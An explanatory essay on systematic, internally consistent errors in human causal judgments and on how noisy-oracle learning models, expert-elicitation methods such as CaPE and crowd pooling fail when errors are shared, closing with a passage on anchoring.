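# Systematic, internally consistent errors in human judgments of causal effects, and how to model them

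## Causal judgments and the kinds of error in them

A causal judgment is a person's answer to a question about cause and effect, such as whether a herbal remedy shortens colds, how much a training course improves someone's chance of a job, or which of two treatments would do more good. Some errors in these judgments vary from one occasion to the next, so that a person says 30 percent today and 45 percent tomorrow. Others recur in the same direction whenever the question comes up, and they fit the person's other answers because all of the answers follow from one mistaken belief. Anyone who collects human answers in order to learn from them can get rid of the errors that vary by asking more questions, but this does much less about errors that repeat, and may do nothing about those that are also consistent with the person's other answers.

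### Causal effects and correlations

A causal effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, compared with not intervening. To intervene on something is to set its value, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving everything else to run as usual. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines the effect through two "potential outcomes". For a person with a cold, Y(1) is the outcome if that person takes the remedy, Y(0) is the outcome if not, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes this difference, because each person either takes the remedy or doesn't. Researchers therefore usually try to estimate its average over a population.

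A correlation comes from comparing different people, and it can be large even when the effect is zero. Suppose the remedy does nothing. Of 200 people with colds, 100 have mild colds and 100 have severe ones. Within a week, 90 percent of the mild colds and 30 percent of the severe ones clear up, whether or not people take the remedy. But people with mild colds feel well enough to walk to the shop, so 80 of them take the remedy, compared with 20 of the people with severe colds. Then 78 of the 100 people who take it recover within the week (72 mild cases and 6 severe), compared with only 42 of the 100 who don't.

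The users' recovery rate is 36 percentage points higher, but the remedy has no causal effect. The gap comes from severity, which influences both who takes the remedy and who recovers. Statisticians call this confounding, and a bigger sample would not remove it. With 200 million people the gap would still be about 36 points, and someone who judged the remedy from observation alone would only become more certain that it works.

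One way to avoid this error is to compare people whose cases are equally severe. Among mild cases, users and non-users recover equally often, and the same is true among severe cases, so averaging the two comparisons over the population gives the correct effect, zero. This works only if severity is the sole confounder, or if the researcher has measured the others too. The other way is to randomise who gets the treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a trial in which a coin flip decides who gets a drug for high blood pressure. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes such a drug, but in the trial they do not.

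"Does the remedy help?" is also a different question from "Did it help me?" Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a borrowed example. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. Saying heads rather than tails makes no difference on average, so the interventional effect is zero. But given how the coin landed, saying tails would have won you $10,000. A person asked whether a remedy helps on average may well answer whether it helped them.

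### Causal graphs, independence and updating

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In the case of the colds, one arrow runs from severity to taking the remedy and another from severity to recovery. There is no arrow from the remedy to recovery, which amounts to claiming that the remedy has no direct effect on recovery. Intervening on a variable corresponds to erasing the arrows that point into it. If a coin flip determines who takes the remedy, the arrow from severity to the remedy disappears, and so does the correlation between the remedy and recovery.

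Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if, once you know the third, knowing one of them doesn't help you predict the other. Remedy and recovery are correlated across all 200 people, but they are independent among people with mild colds and among people with severe colds. The Markov condition is the general rule that links arrows to data. Under this condition, a variable is independent of its non-effects once you know its direct causes.

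Under this rule, data can count against a graph, but they do not always identify a single graph. A believer in the remedy might think that it makes colds mild and that mildness then brings recovery. The believer's graph is remedy → severity → recovery, while the true one is remedy ← severity → recovery. Both imply that remedy and recovery are independent once you know severity, and neither implies any other independence. Wang and colleagues call such graphs Markov equivalent, and tests of independence on observed data cannot tell them apart. Among the 200 people, users mostly have mild colds, just as the believer's false graph predicts. To tell the two graphs apart, someone would have to randomise the remedy or record how bad each cold was before the person took anything.

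Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a belief should change with evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a remedy has a 20 percent chance of working, and then a trial favours it. Trials of this kind favour 80 percent of the remedies that work and 20 percent of those that don't. Out of 100 remedies like this one, 20 work, and 16 of those pass the trial; 80 don't work, and 16 of those pass as well. Half of the remedies that pass actually work, so the doctor's belief should rise to 50 percent. The rule takes the starting belief and the two trial percentages as given, so someone who gets them from a false causal graph can apply it correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion.

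### Three questions

People make at least three kinds of causal judgment: whether A causes B, how strongly it does, and which of two actions has the better effect. A person can get one of these right and another wrong.

*Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, a set of psychological experiments on how people reason from causes to effects and from effects to causes, divides causal judgment into steps. The reasoner has to model which causes are relevant, assign strengths to them, allow for causes that may or may not be present, and combine all of this into a judgment. Errors can enter at each step, so a person may model the relevant causes correctly but misjudge their strengths.

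Asking people to compare two options instead of estimating each effect numerically removes only the bias that both options share. If someone overrates every remedy by 20 points, the error cancels when they compare two remedies. If they overrate only the herbal ones, the whole error remains when they compare a herbal remedy with another kind.

### Bias and variance

Suppose one person answers the same numerical question many times. The answers have an average, and they scatter around it. The distance from the average to the truth is the bias, and the average squared distance of the answers from their own average is the variance. The usual measure of overall inaccuracy, the mean squared error, is the sum of two parts:

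mean squared error = bias² + variance

The proof takes one line. Write each error as b + e, where b is the bias and e is the part that changes from answer to answer and averages to zero. The square is b² + 2be + e². The middle term averages to zero, which leaves the squared bias and the variance. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation is "completely trivial" and extremely important all the same. (Kahneman's "noise" is mostly variability between people, such as insurance underwriters who price the same case differently. The arithmetic is the same.)

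Averaging n answers with independent scatter divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. If a judge's answers have a bias of 20 points and a standard deviation of 15, the mean squared error of a single answer is the squared bias plus the variance, or 400 + 225 = 625. Averaging 25 answers reduces it to 400 + 225/25 = 409, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 400.

Real answers follow roughly this pattern. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports figures from an experiment by Vul and Pashler, who asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess. The mean squared error was 555 for first guesses, 638 for second guesses and 508 for the average of the two. If the errors in the two guesses had been unrelated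 and centred on zero, the average would have had a mean squared error of about 298. When the guesses were three weeks apart, the figure for the average was 447, compared with the 288 that unrelated errors would have given. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with students in Leuven and again found that averaging helped, both immediately and after three weeks.

So averaging a person's two guesses helps, but much of the error carries over from one guess to the next. The questions were not causal, and asking for a different guess may have pushed the two answers further apart than they would otherwise be. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found that averaging even many estimates from one person is hardly ever more accurate than averaging two estimates from different people.

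There is good evidence that causal judgments are biased in the strict sense. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* describes earlier studies by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman in which people predicted an effect from a cause. Participants focused on the cause in the question and neglected other possible causes, so their estimates were too low. Suppose a cause produces an effect 40 percent of the time on its own, and other causes independently produce it 75 percent of the time. The right answer is 85 percent, because the effect is absent only when both fail to produce it (0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15). Someone who considers only the first cause would answer 40 percent, and would presumably give the same answer if asked again.

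Someone who sees only people's answers can measure their variance but not their bias, because bias is measured against the correct answer. As Kahneman points out to Nesterak, an organisation can give its staff the same case and measure how much their judgments vary without knowing the correct answer.

### Three judges

Three imaginary judges estimate how many percentage points each of ten home remedies for a cold adds to the chance of recovering within a week. In this example, none of the remedies has any effect, so the right answer is always 0 and each estimate below equals its error.

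| Measure | Anna, first round | Anna, second round | Boris, both rounds | Clara, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot tea | +10 | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| Hot soup | −10 | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Warm bath | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Scarf | −10 | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Extra blanket | −10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Open window | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Cold shower | +10 | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Iced water | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
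| Thin coat | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Cool bedroom | −10 | +10 | −10 | −10 |

In any single round, the judges are equally inaccurate, each with a mean squared error of 100. Each judge's errors also average to zero over the ten questions, so a check for a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate would find none. The bias that matters here is a tendency to err in one direction on a particular question.

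Anna's errors are random, which means they vary between repetitions of a question and average out. Averaging her two rounds reduces the mean squared error from 100 to 40, and averaging more rounds would bring it towards zero. She fits the description of a noisy oracle, which gives the correct answer plus an independent random error each time.

Boris makes systematic errors, which keep their direction when someone repeats the question. He has picked up ten separate pieces of misinformation, so repeating the same questions doesn't help, but asking him about more measures does. Suppose a learner wants to know whether warming measures work better than cooling ones. Boris's answers average +2 for the five warming measures and −2 for the five cooling ones, a gap of 4 points. Because his mistakes are unrelated, that gap would shrink towards the true value of zero as the learner asked about more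 measures of each kind.

Clara believes that warmth cures colds, and all her answers follow from this false model. Her error is coherent, meaning that it is systematic and her answers are consistent with one another. She rates warming measures 20 points higher than cooling ones, and the gap would still be 20 points if she judged another hundred measures. Coherent error can come from a false causal graph or from a shifted starting point, as in anchoring, where an early figure pulls all of a person's later estimates towards it.

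In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a biased team at a shooting arcade whose five shots all land off target in the same area, so an onlooker would expect the next shot to land there too. Boris's errors can be predicted this way only on questions he has already answered, while Clara's can also be predicted on a question she hasn't been asked yet, such as one about a hot-water bottle.

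### What agreement between answers is evidence of

An observer who does not know the truth can still notice Clara's pattern. If her answers were ten independent coin flips between +10 and −10, the chance that every warming measure would get a plus and every cooling measure a minus would be 1 in 1,024. The observer can fairly conclude that the ten answers have a common source. But a judge who knew the facts in a world where warmth did cure colds would answer exactly as Clara does. A fourth judge, convinced that cold air cures colds, would reverse every sign and be just as consistent.

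Philosophers have argued over a general version of this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls the alternative systems objection. The objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. The entry also cites C. I. Lewis's observation that several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable. Agreement supports the truth in this way only if the reports are independent, meaning that once you know the fact itself, one report gives no further information about the other. Each report must also be some evidence for the fact on its own. If neither is, even close agreement doesn't change the probability.

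The doctor's trial illustrates both conditions. One favourable trial raised the belief from 20 percent to 50 percent. A second, independent trial of the same quality would raise it to 80 percent, but a photocopy of the first would add nothing. Even a hundred trials would leave the original 20 percent unchanged if they passed every remedy whether or not it worked. Clara's ten answers are like the photocopies because her belief about warmth determines all of them, so a learner who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

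Consistent judgments are sometimes also accurate. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, had people estimate the number of asterisks on a screen. After twelve practice trials with feedback, they were much more accurate, and they varied so little that averaging their own repeated estimates no longer helped. The feedback had corrected their answers toward the true count, but a person's everyday beliefs about colds often get no such correction. Kahneman's remarks to Nesterak suggest that people don't notice this, because intuition makes "coherent stories" that give them confidence, and that others trust them because they are confident.

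### Who asks

Scientists ask experts for causal graphs when several graphs fit the data. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes a method for asking an expert about one pair of variables at a time, including whether there is an arrow between them and which way it points. The method treats the answers as noisy, updates the probabilities of whole graphs after each one, and selects the next question by how informative its answer is expected to be.

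An AI assistant that tries to work out what its user wants often relies on the user's actions. Someone who buys a remedy may want to recover and think it works, or may just like the taste. Because people act on what they expect their actions to cause, the assistant is also interpreting the user's causal judgments, whether or not its designers planned for that.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI laboratories ask raters which of two outputs is better and train a model on a reward inferred from their choices. If the outputs give advice on treating a cold, the rater is also judging which advice would have the better effect, and Clara will tend to pick the one that recommends blankets. Averaging over many raters removes the errors that differ between them, but it would not remove a belief about warmth that most of them shared, however many raters a laboratory hired.

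## How noisy-oracle models learn from causal answers, and where they fail

A program that learns from people's causal answers needs a rule for how much to update its estimates after each answer. Most such rules treat the person as a noisy oracle, whose errors are random. Enough answers will lead the program to the truth if that assumption holds, but if the errors come from one false belief, it will reach the wrong conclusion just as quickly.

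### Three models of a fallible person

In the simplest noisy-oracle model, the program, or learner, assumes that the person answers every yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability r, whatever they said before. By Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by r/(1 − r), and each "no" divides them by the same factor, which is 9 if the person is right 90 percent of the time. A learner that starts at even odds on whether a remedy works reaches 9 to 1 after one yes and 81 to 1 after two, then falls back to 9 to 1 if the third answer is no.

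A fixed error rate is implausible when some questions are harder than others. In a Boltzmann-rational model, errors become rarer as the gap between the options grows. If the options are worth u(A) and u(B) to the person, then

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is very large, they almost always choose the better option. For choices between two options, the formula is the one Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Suppose u is the number of percentage points a remedy adds to the chance of recovery, and β is 0.1 per point. The person then picks the better of two remedies 62 percent of the time if the remedies differ by 5 points, and 88 percent of the time if they differ by 20. The learner inverts the formula, so if someone chooses one remedy 88 percent of the time, it infers a gap of 20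 points.

Now let Clara, who believes that warmth cures colds, choose between hot tea and iced water. Neither does anything, but she thinks they are 20 points apart, so she picks tea 88 percent of the time. The learner can't put this down to noise, because with a true gap of zero the model predicts 50 percent at every value of β. It has to conclude that tea is better. (Some versions of the model calculate each option's value from the person's internal dynamics, meaning what they believe their actions will bring about, and these at least have a place for a false belief.)

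*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) covers the case where several people answer the same questions and nobody knows the right answers. Each person has a table of error rates, giving the probability of each reply for each possible true answer. The procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates everyone's table by comparing their replies with that guess, recalculates the answers using the tables, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

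This can correct some systematic error. If one annotator calls too many remedies effective, their table will reflect it and the learner will give their yeses less weight. But the model assumes that annotators err independently given the true answer. Suppose five people judge 50 warming measures and 50 cooling ones, all of them useless. Three share Clara's belief and say that every warming measure works and no cooling measure does. The other two correctly say that nothing works. The majority vote counts the warming measures as effective, so after the first pass the three believers appear never to err and the other two appear to miss every effective remedy. The second pass changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

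### Asking an expert for a causal graph

*Causal Preference Elicitation*, by Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, applies the noisy-oracle idea to whole causal graphs. Their method, CaPE, starts from candidate graphs that another program has generated from observational data.

In CaPE, the expert answers a question about a pair of variables in one of three ways: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or there is no direct link. CaPE models the answer in two stages, each with its own β and a logistic curve like the one in the Boltzmann formula. The first stage gives the probability that the expert reports a link, which rises with the strength of the arrow in the candidate graph. The second gives the probability that an expert who reports a link says A causes B rather than the reverse.

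For illustration, suppose that an expert notices a real link 90 percent of the time and then gets its direction right 90 percent of the time. Where there is no link, the expert reports one 10 percent of the time and picks a direction at random. The model then predicts these answers:

| Relation in the candidate graph | Expert says A → B | Expert says B → A | Expert says no direct link |
|---|---|---|---|
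| A → B | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| B → A | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| No direct link | 5% | 5% | 90% |

CaPE updates by multiplying each candidate graph's weight by the probability that graph gives to the expert's answer, then rescaling the weights to add up to one. For example, observational data cannot distinguish between two graphs of the cold remedy, remedy → severity → recovery and remedy ← severity → recovery. Suppose they start at even odds. If the expert says that the remedy makes colds milder, the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of the first graph, because it gives that answer a probability of 81 percent and the second gives it 9 percent. If the expert says that remedy and severity have no direct link, the odds stay even, because both graphs give that answer a probability of 10 percent.

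CaPE chooses its next question by expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the graph. This gain is the uncertainty of the predicted answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the graph were known. In the example, the three answers about remedy and severity have predicted probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 percent, or 1.37 bits of uncertainty. If the graph were known, the probabilities would be 81, 9 and 10 percent, or 0.89 bits, so the expected gain is 0.48 bits. A question about severity and recovery has an expected gain of zero because both graphs contain the same arrow there.

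Real problems have too many possible graphs to list, so CaPE keeps a sample of several hundred or more. When a few graphs hold most of the weight, it copies the high-weight graphs, drops the low-weight ones, and restores variety by proposing small random changes, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow.

The best-known dataset in *Causal Preference Elicitation* (CaPE) comes from Sachs and colleagues, who measured 11 signalling proteins in human T cells. CaPE used 853 observations made without intervention, and it used the standard reference network of 17 arrows both to simulate the expert's answers and to score the results. The candidate graphs differed from the reference by about 29 arrows on average at the start and by about 15 after 40 questions. F1 for directed arrows, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, rose from about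 0.22 to 0.60.

Asking random questions also worked well, reducing the difference to about 17 arrows and raising the score to about 0.55. So most of the improvement came from having a good expert to ask. Choosing the questions carefully helped most around the twentieth question, when the difference was about 18 arrows, compared with 22 for random questions.

### What the consistency theorem assumes

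*Causal Preference Elicitation* proves that, with enough questions, CaPE's beliefs concentrate on the true graph, except for any arrows that remain indistinguishable. The theorem requires that the expert's most probable answer is correct for every pair, which the paper calls non-adversarial feedback, and that CaPE asks about every ambiguous pair infinitely often.

The proof tracks the odds of a wrong graph against the true one. Each answer multiplies these odds by the probability of the answer under the wrong graph, divided by its probability under the true graph. If the answers follow the true graph's probabilities, the logarithm of this ratio is negative on average, so the odds go to zero by the law of large numbers.

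This argument assumes that the learner has the right model of the expert, including the error rates. Without it, the learner can reach the wrong conclusion even when the expert's most frequent answer is correct. Suppose A and B have no direct link, and an expert who tends to see causes everywhere says "no link" 40 percent of the time, A → B 35 percent and B → A 25 percent. A learner using the table above treats "A → B" as strong evidence for an arrow, because in the table that answer is rare when there is no link. It gives less weight to "no link", because experts sometimes overlook real links. On average, each of this expert's answers shifts the odds towards the false arrow by a factor of about 1.27, and after a hundred answers the learner is almost certain that the arrow exists.

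Clara fails the condition because her most probable answer about hot tea is wrong. The word "non-adversarial" is a little misleading, since an honest expert with a false graph would break the condition just as a liar would.

The theorem also assumes that the expert's answers are independent given the true graph. Coherent errors violate this assumption, because one mistake in the expert's own graph can make several answers wrong together.

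### Tests with the wrong kind of error

Real experts won't follow the assumed model exactly, so *Causal Preference Elicitation* also tests CaPE on simulated experts who deviate from it. In one test, the expert's reliability varies from pair to pair. In another, the expert changes 20 percent of directional answers to "no link", and two more tests use much noisier experts. CaPE did about as well as the simpler ways of choosing questions or better, and its performance did not collapse even with the noisiest expert.

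That is an achievement, given how much CaPE trusted the expert in these tests. With the settings used, the formula implies that the expert overlooks a link of typical strength about once in ten billion answers, unless the code sets a minimum probability, as the paper suggests it could. By the same formula, even the expert the paper calls "very noisy" notices such a link 91 percent of the time. CaPE also had a favourable start, because the initial graphs were noisy copies of the true one.

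The test closest to coherent error is called "systematic directional bias". The simulated expert first produces an answer in the usual way, then, if the answer is an arrow, reverses it with probability 0.15. These errors are still random, so if the true relation is A → B and someone asks repeatedly, the expert says A → B about 85 percent of the time and the reversals average out. Arrows in either direction are also equally likely to be reversed, whereas an expert who believed that stress causes every illness would always draw the arrow from stress to the illness.

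If the learner asks about each pair only once, the reversals behave like Boris's separate pieces of misinformation, because the learner can't correct them by asking again. Even then, a reversal on one pair is independent of a reversal on the next. None of the tests includes an expert who answers every question from a false graph. The paper acknowledges that real experts' judgments may be correlated or systematically miscalibrated, and leaves better models of them to future work.

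### Other simulated experts

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) runs eight causal discovery algorithms on the same data and combines their votes on each link. If a sizeable minority of the algorithms find a link, the method consults an expert on whether to keep it, and on its direction when the algorithms disagree. The expert cannot add a link that the algorithms missed, a restriction Tench and Demeester chose partly because people tend to mistake correlation for causation.

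Tench and Demeester simulate an expert who is right in a fixed percentage of cases, which they assume to be above 50%. Unusually, they count "yes" as the right answer to whether two variables are linked if one causes the other either directly or through other variables. They made this choice for realism, because a person generally has to consider every other variable in the system to know that a link is direct.

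An expert of this kind makes systematic errors about direct links. A chain of five variables, each causing the next, has four direct arrows but ten pairs in which one variable causes the other. Even if the expert understands the chain perfectly, they will wrongly confirm a direct link for the other six pairs, and will repeat those errors if asked again. CaPE would treat those answers as evidence for six false arrows. When Tench and Demeester substituted an expert who knew which links were direct, the final graphs contained fewer false arrows and just as many true ones.

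An experiment on 50 human genes in *Causal Preference Elicitation* may involve a similar confusion between direct and indirect effects. The simulated expert answers from laboratory tests of whether disturbing one gene changes the activity of another, which can happen through other genes. The scoring uses the same tests, so an indirect effect that CaPE labels as direct doesn't count as a mistake.

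In *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery of Mixtures of Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Björkman, Loría and colleagues (2026) study populations in which different groups follow different causal graphs. They ask an expert for the probability that each arrow exists. Their main tests use a simulated expert who is 90 percent reliable, and they also vary the reliability. They treat the expert's beliefs about different arrows as independent and assume that the expert knows something about the true graph.

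The way these models convert confidence into evidence makes false beliefs damaging. The method assumes that the expert has watched imaginary experiments, all of them correct, and calculates how many would have produced the stated confidence. If the expert began with a mild preference for middling probabilities (a Beta(2, 2) distribution), a stated 90 percent counts as 8 successful experiments and 99 percent counts as 98. An answer of exactly 0 or 1 removes every graph that contradicts it, and no amount of data can bring those graphs back. Björkman and colleagues think it desirable for strongly held opinions to have more influence. That is true for an expert whose confidence tracks accuracy, but Clara would get the same influence for being equally sure, even when she is wrong.

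### The odds calculation

The damage a false belief can do is easiest to see with the fixed-error-rate oracle. The learner assumes 90 percent reliability, so each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 9, which adds or subtracts 2.20 (the natural logarithm of 9) on a logarithmic scale. The average change in log odds per answer is therefore 2.20 × (share of correct answers − share of wrong answers).

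| How the person answers | Correct answers | Average change in log-odds per answer | Odds after ten typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors at the assumed rate | 90% | +1.76 | 43 million to 1 for the truth |
| Independent errors at a higher rate | 85% | +1.54 | 4.8 million to 1 for the truth |
| Coin flips | 50% | 0 | Even |
| A false belief, voiced 90% of the time | 10% | −1.76 | 43 million to 1 against the truth |

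In the second row, the learner has the error rate wrong by half, but this hardly matters because it only makes the learner somewhat too confident in the right conclusion. The last row describes someone who believes that a useless remedy works and says so nine times out of ten. Nine of ten answers are then wrong and one is right, which leaves a net factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million, in favor of the wrong conclusion.

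Undoing this would take 13 independent trials like the one in the doctor example, each of which shifts the odds by a factor of 4. A more cautious learner would eventually become just as confident in the wrong answer. If it assumed only 60 percent reliability, each answer would shift the odds by a factor of 1.5, and ten answers would leave odds of about 26 to 1 against the truth. After 54 answers, the odds would reach the same 43 million to 1. Lowering β in a model of raters' preferences has much the same effect, because the learner still moves toward the wrong answer, only more slowly.

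More answers help the learner only if the expert is right more than 50 percent of the time. In Tench and Demeester's simulations, an expert likewise had to be better than chance to improve on voting without one. *Causal Preference Elicitation* also cites a simulation by Ankan and Textor in which an expert who oriented two out of three arrows correctly was enough to beat methods that used data alone. These results suggest that experts with moderate overall accuracy can help. But an expert who is right 80 percent of the time on average can still be nearly always wrong on a handful of questions, and on those questions more answers make the learner worse.

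Observational data can sometimes reveal an expert's mistake, but usually not on the pairs of variables that CaPE queries. CaPE selects pairs on which the candidate graphs disagree, and the graphs tend to disagree where the data couldn't settle the matter, as with the remedy and severity.

### One opinion, many answers

A learner can also err when it has estimated an expert's reliability correctly. Suppose a person's opinions are right 90 percent of the time, and they repeat the same opinion whenever someone asks. The odds that the opinion is right are 9 to 1 after one answer and still 9 to 1 after ten. A learner that counts each answer as new evidence will calculate odds of 9¹⁰ to 1, about 3.5 billion to 1, even though the opinion is wrong one time in ten.

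The formal set-up of *Causal Preference Elicitation* describes the expert's answers as a table with one entry for each pair. The learner uncovers the table entry by entry, so asking about the same pair again would uncover the same entry. Yet the consistency theorem needs an unlimited number of fresh answers about each ambiguous pair. The simulated expert provides them by drawing a new answer every time. People's repeated answers are less independent, as the experiments on repeated guesses showed.

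A better model would separate the opinion from the person's report of it. If the opinion is right 90 percent of the time and the person reports it correctly 90 percent of the time, one yes justifies odds of 4.6 to 1, two justify 8.1 to 1, and three justify 8.9 to 1. The odds never pass 9 to 1, however often the learner asks. For Clara, the model would need a further layer to represent the one opinion about warmth behind her answers to different questions. The limit is difficult to set because it depends on how often opinions like this one are false, which can't be learned from the answers alone.

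### Convergence to the closest wrong model

A learner's model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the process that produced the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as independent observations accumulate, a Bayesian learner with such a model concentrates its beliefs on the hypothesis closest to the real process, or on several if they tie. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, obtained the corresponding result for maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian method of estimation.

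The "closest" hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real answer probabilities. This divergence is the average, over the answers the person might give, of the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's real probability to the probability the hypothesis assigns it, with each answer weighted by its real probability. It is zero if the hypothesis assigns every answer its real probability, and positive otherwise.

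For example, the expert who sees causes everywhere answered A → B 35 percent of the time, B → A 25 percent and "no link" 40 percent. The divergence of these answers from the true hypothesis, no link, is 0.76, but their divergence from the false hypothesis A → B is only 0.52, so the learner ends up with the false arrow. A routine comparison of predicted and observed answers would reveal the poor fit, because under A → B the learner should have heard "A → B" 81 percent of the time rather than 35 percent.

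Such a comparison wouldn't reveal the error of a person who voices a false belief 90 percent of the time. Their answers have zero divergence from the hypothesis "the remedy works", because a reliable person would also say yes 90 percent of the time if the remedy did work. The learner's model therefore fits the answers perfectly while being wrong about the remedy. White also showed how to correct the stated uncertainty of an estimate when the model is misspecified, but the corrected figure describes uncertainty about the closest hypothesis, which here is the false one.

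### Pooling a crowd

If one person's false belief can mislead a learner, an obvious response is to ask many people. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue for building causal graphs this way in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*. They assume that each contributor knows part of the graph, and that individual errors cancel when judgments are diverse and independent. As evidence that this is practical, they describe earlier work in which roughly 100 participants produced a causal network of 394 variables.

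How much cancels depends on how far the judges' errors coincide. If n judges each give a numerical estimate, the mean squared error of their average is

b² + (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here b is the error that the judges share on average, σ² is the variance of their individual errors around it, and ρ is the correlation between the individual errors of any two judges. The second term is the variance of the average of n individual errors. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances of size σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of size ρσ², and averaging divides this total by n². As the crowd grows, the expected squared error falls towards b² + ρσ².

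Suppose two crowds of judges estimate the effect of a remedy in percentage points, with σ = 20. The first crowd has no shared error. In the second, people overrate the remedy by 10 points on average, and their remaining errors have a correlation of 0.25 because many of them have read the same advice.

| Number of judges | b = 0, ρ = 0 | b = 10, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 500 |
| 20 | 20 | 215 |
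| 100 | 4 | 203 |
| No limit | 0 | 200 |

Going from 20 judges to 100 removes four fifths of the remaining error in the first crowd, but about 6 percent in the second. Pooling is still worth doing in the second crowd, since 20 judges together have less than half the error of one, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the first few judges.

A majority vote on a yes-or-no question can be less accurate than one person chosen at random. If each person independently has a 60 percent chance of holding a false belief, a randomly chosen person is right 40 percent of the time, but a majority vote of 101 such people is right about 2 percent of the time.

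The case for crowdsourced graphs therefore depends on b and ρ, and a network of 394 variables provides no evidence about either. Lin and colleagues also ran a small study in which 20 people judged the causal relations in a textbook network of eight variables about lung disease. Participants' confidence varied a good deal, and they broadly agreed on some questions but not on others. But Lin and colleagues plot the absolute values of the scores, which show how strongly people felt but leave out the sign. Even complete agreement would be as ambiguous as the agreement among Clara's ten answers.

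Lin and colleagues classify experts by how complete their knowledge is and by how accurate, confident and trustworthy they are, and they want models that capture systematic causal errors as well as overall accuracy. But all four properties describe one expert at a time, and none measures whether two experts are wrong about the same things. Where the true graph is known, as it is for the lung network, researchers could measure this directly by comparing participants' errors pair by pair. Recruiting people with different training and sources of information would probably lower ρ, but it would reduce b only if the newcomers were less prone to the shared mistake or made the opposite one.

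## Anchoring: how a starting value shifts a set of judgments

Anchoring is the pull of an initial value or first impression on later estimates. It can make a person's errors coherent even without a false theory of cause and effect. Clara overrates blankets because she believes in warmth, but someone who has just read that a remedy helps 60 percent of people may overrate the next ten remedies only because their estimates started from 60. Whether collecting more judgments would correct the error depends on which of them share the starting value.

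### The wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10 and 45% in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

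People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is higher for the descending series.

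Probabilities can also act as anchors. Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red has a probability of 48 percent. Drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red has a probability of 52 percent. In a study by Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on the first event to betting on a 50 percent chance, and preferred the 50 percent chance to the second event, so they chose the less likely option both times. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from 90 or 10 percent and don't adjust far enough. If so, people will overestimate the chance that a treatment works when every step in a chain must succeed, and underestimate the chance of an outcome that any of several causes can produce.

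Anchoring may also distort how sure people say they are. When people give a range that should contain the truth 98 percent of the time, the truth falls outside it about 30 percent of the time, perhaps because they start from their best guess and don't go far enough in either direction. Stated confidence also depends on the form of the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values of quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, each chosen so that the group would give odds of 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a particular side of it. A second group was shown those values and asked for the odds, and their median answer was 3 to 1. In the earlier example of Björkman and colleagues' method, stating 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1) instead of 90 percent would cut the number of imaginary successful experiments from 8 to 2.

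### Coherent arbitrariness

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested how an arbitrary number affects a series of judgments. They showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories and wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Some of these answers led to real purchases.

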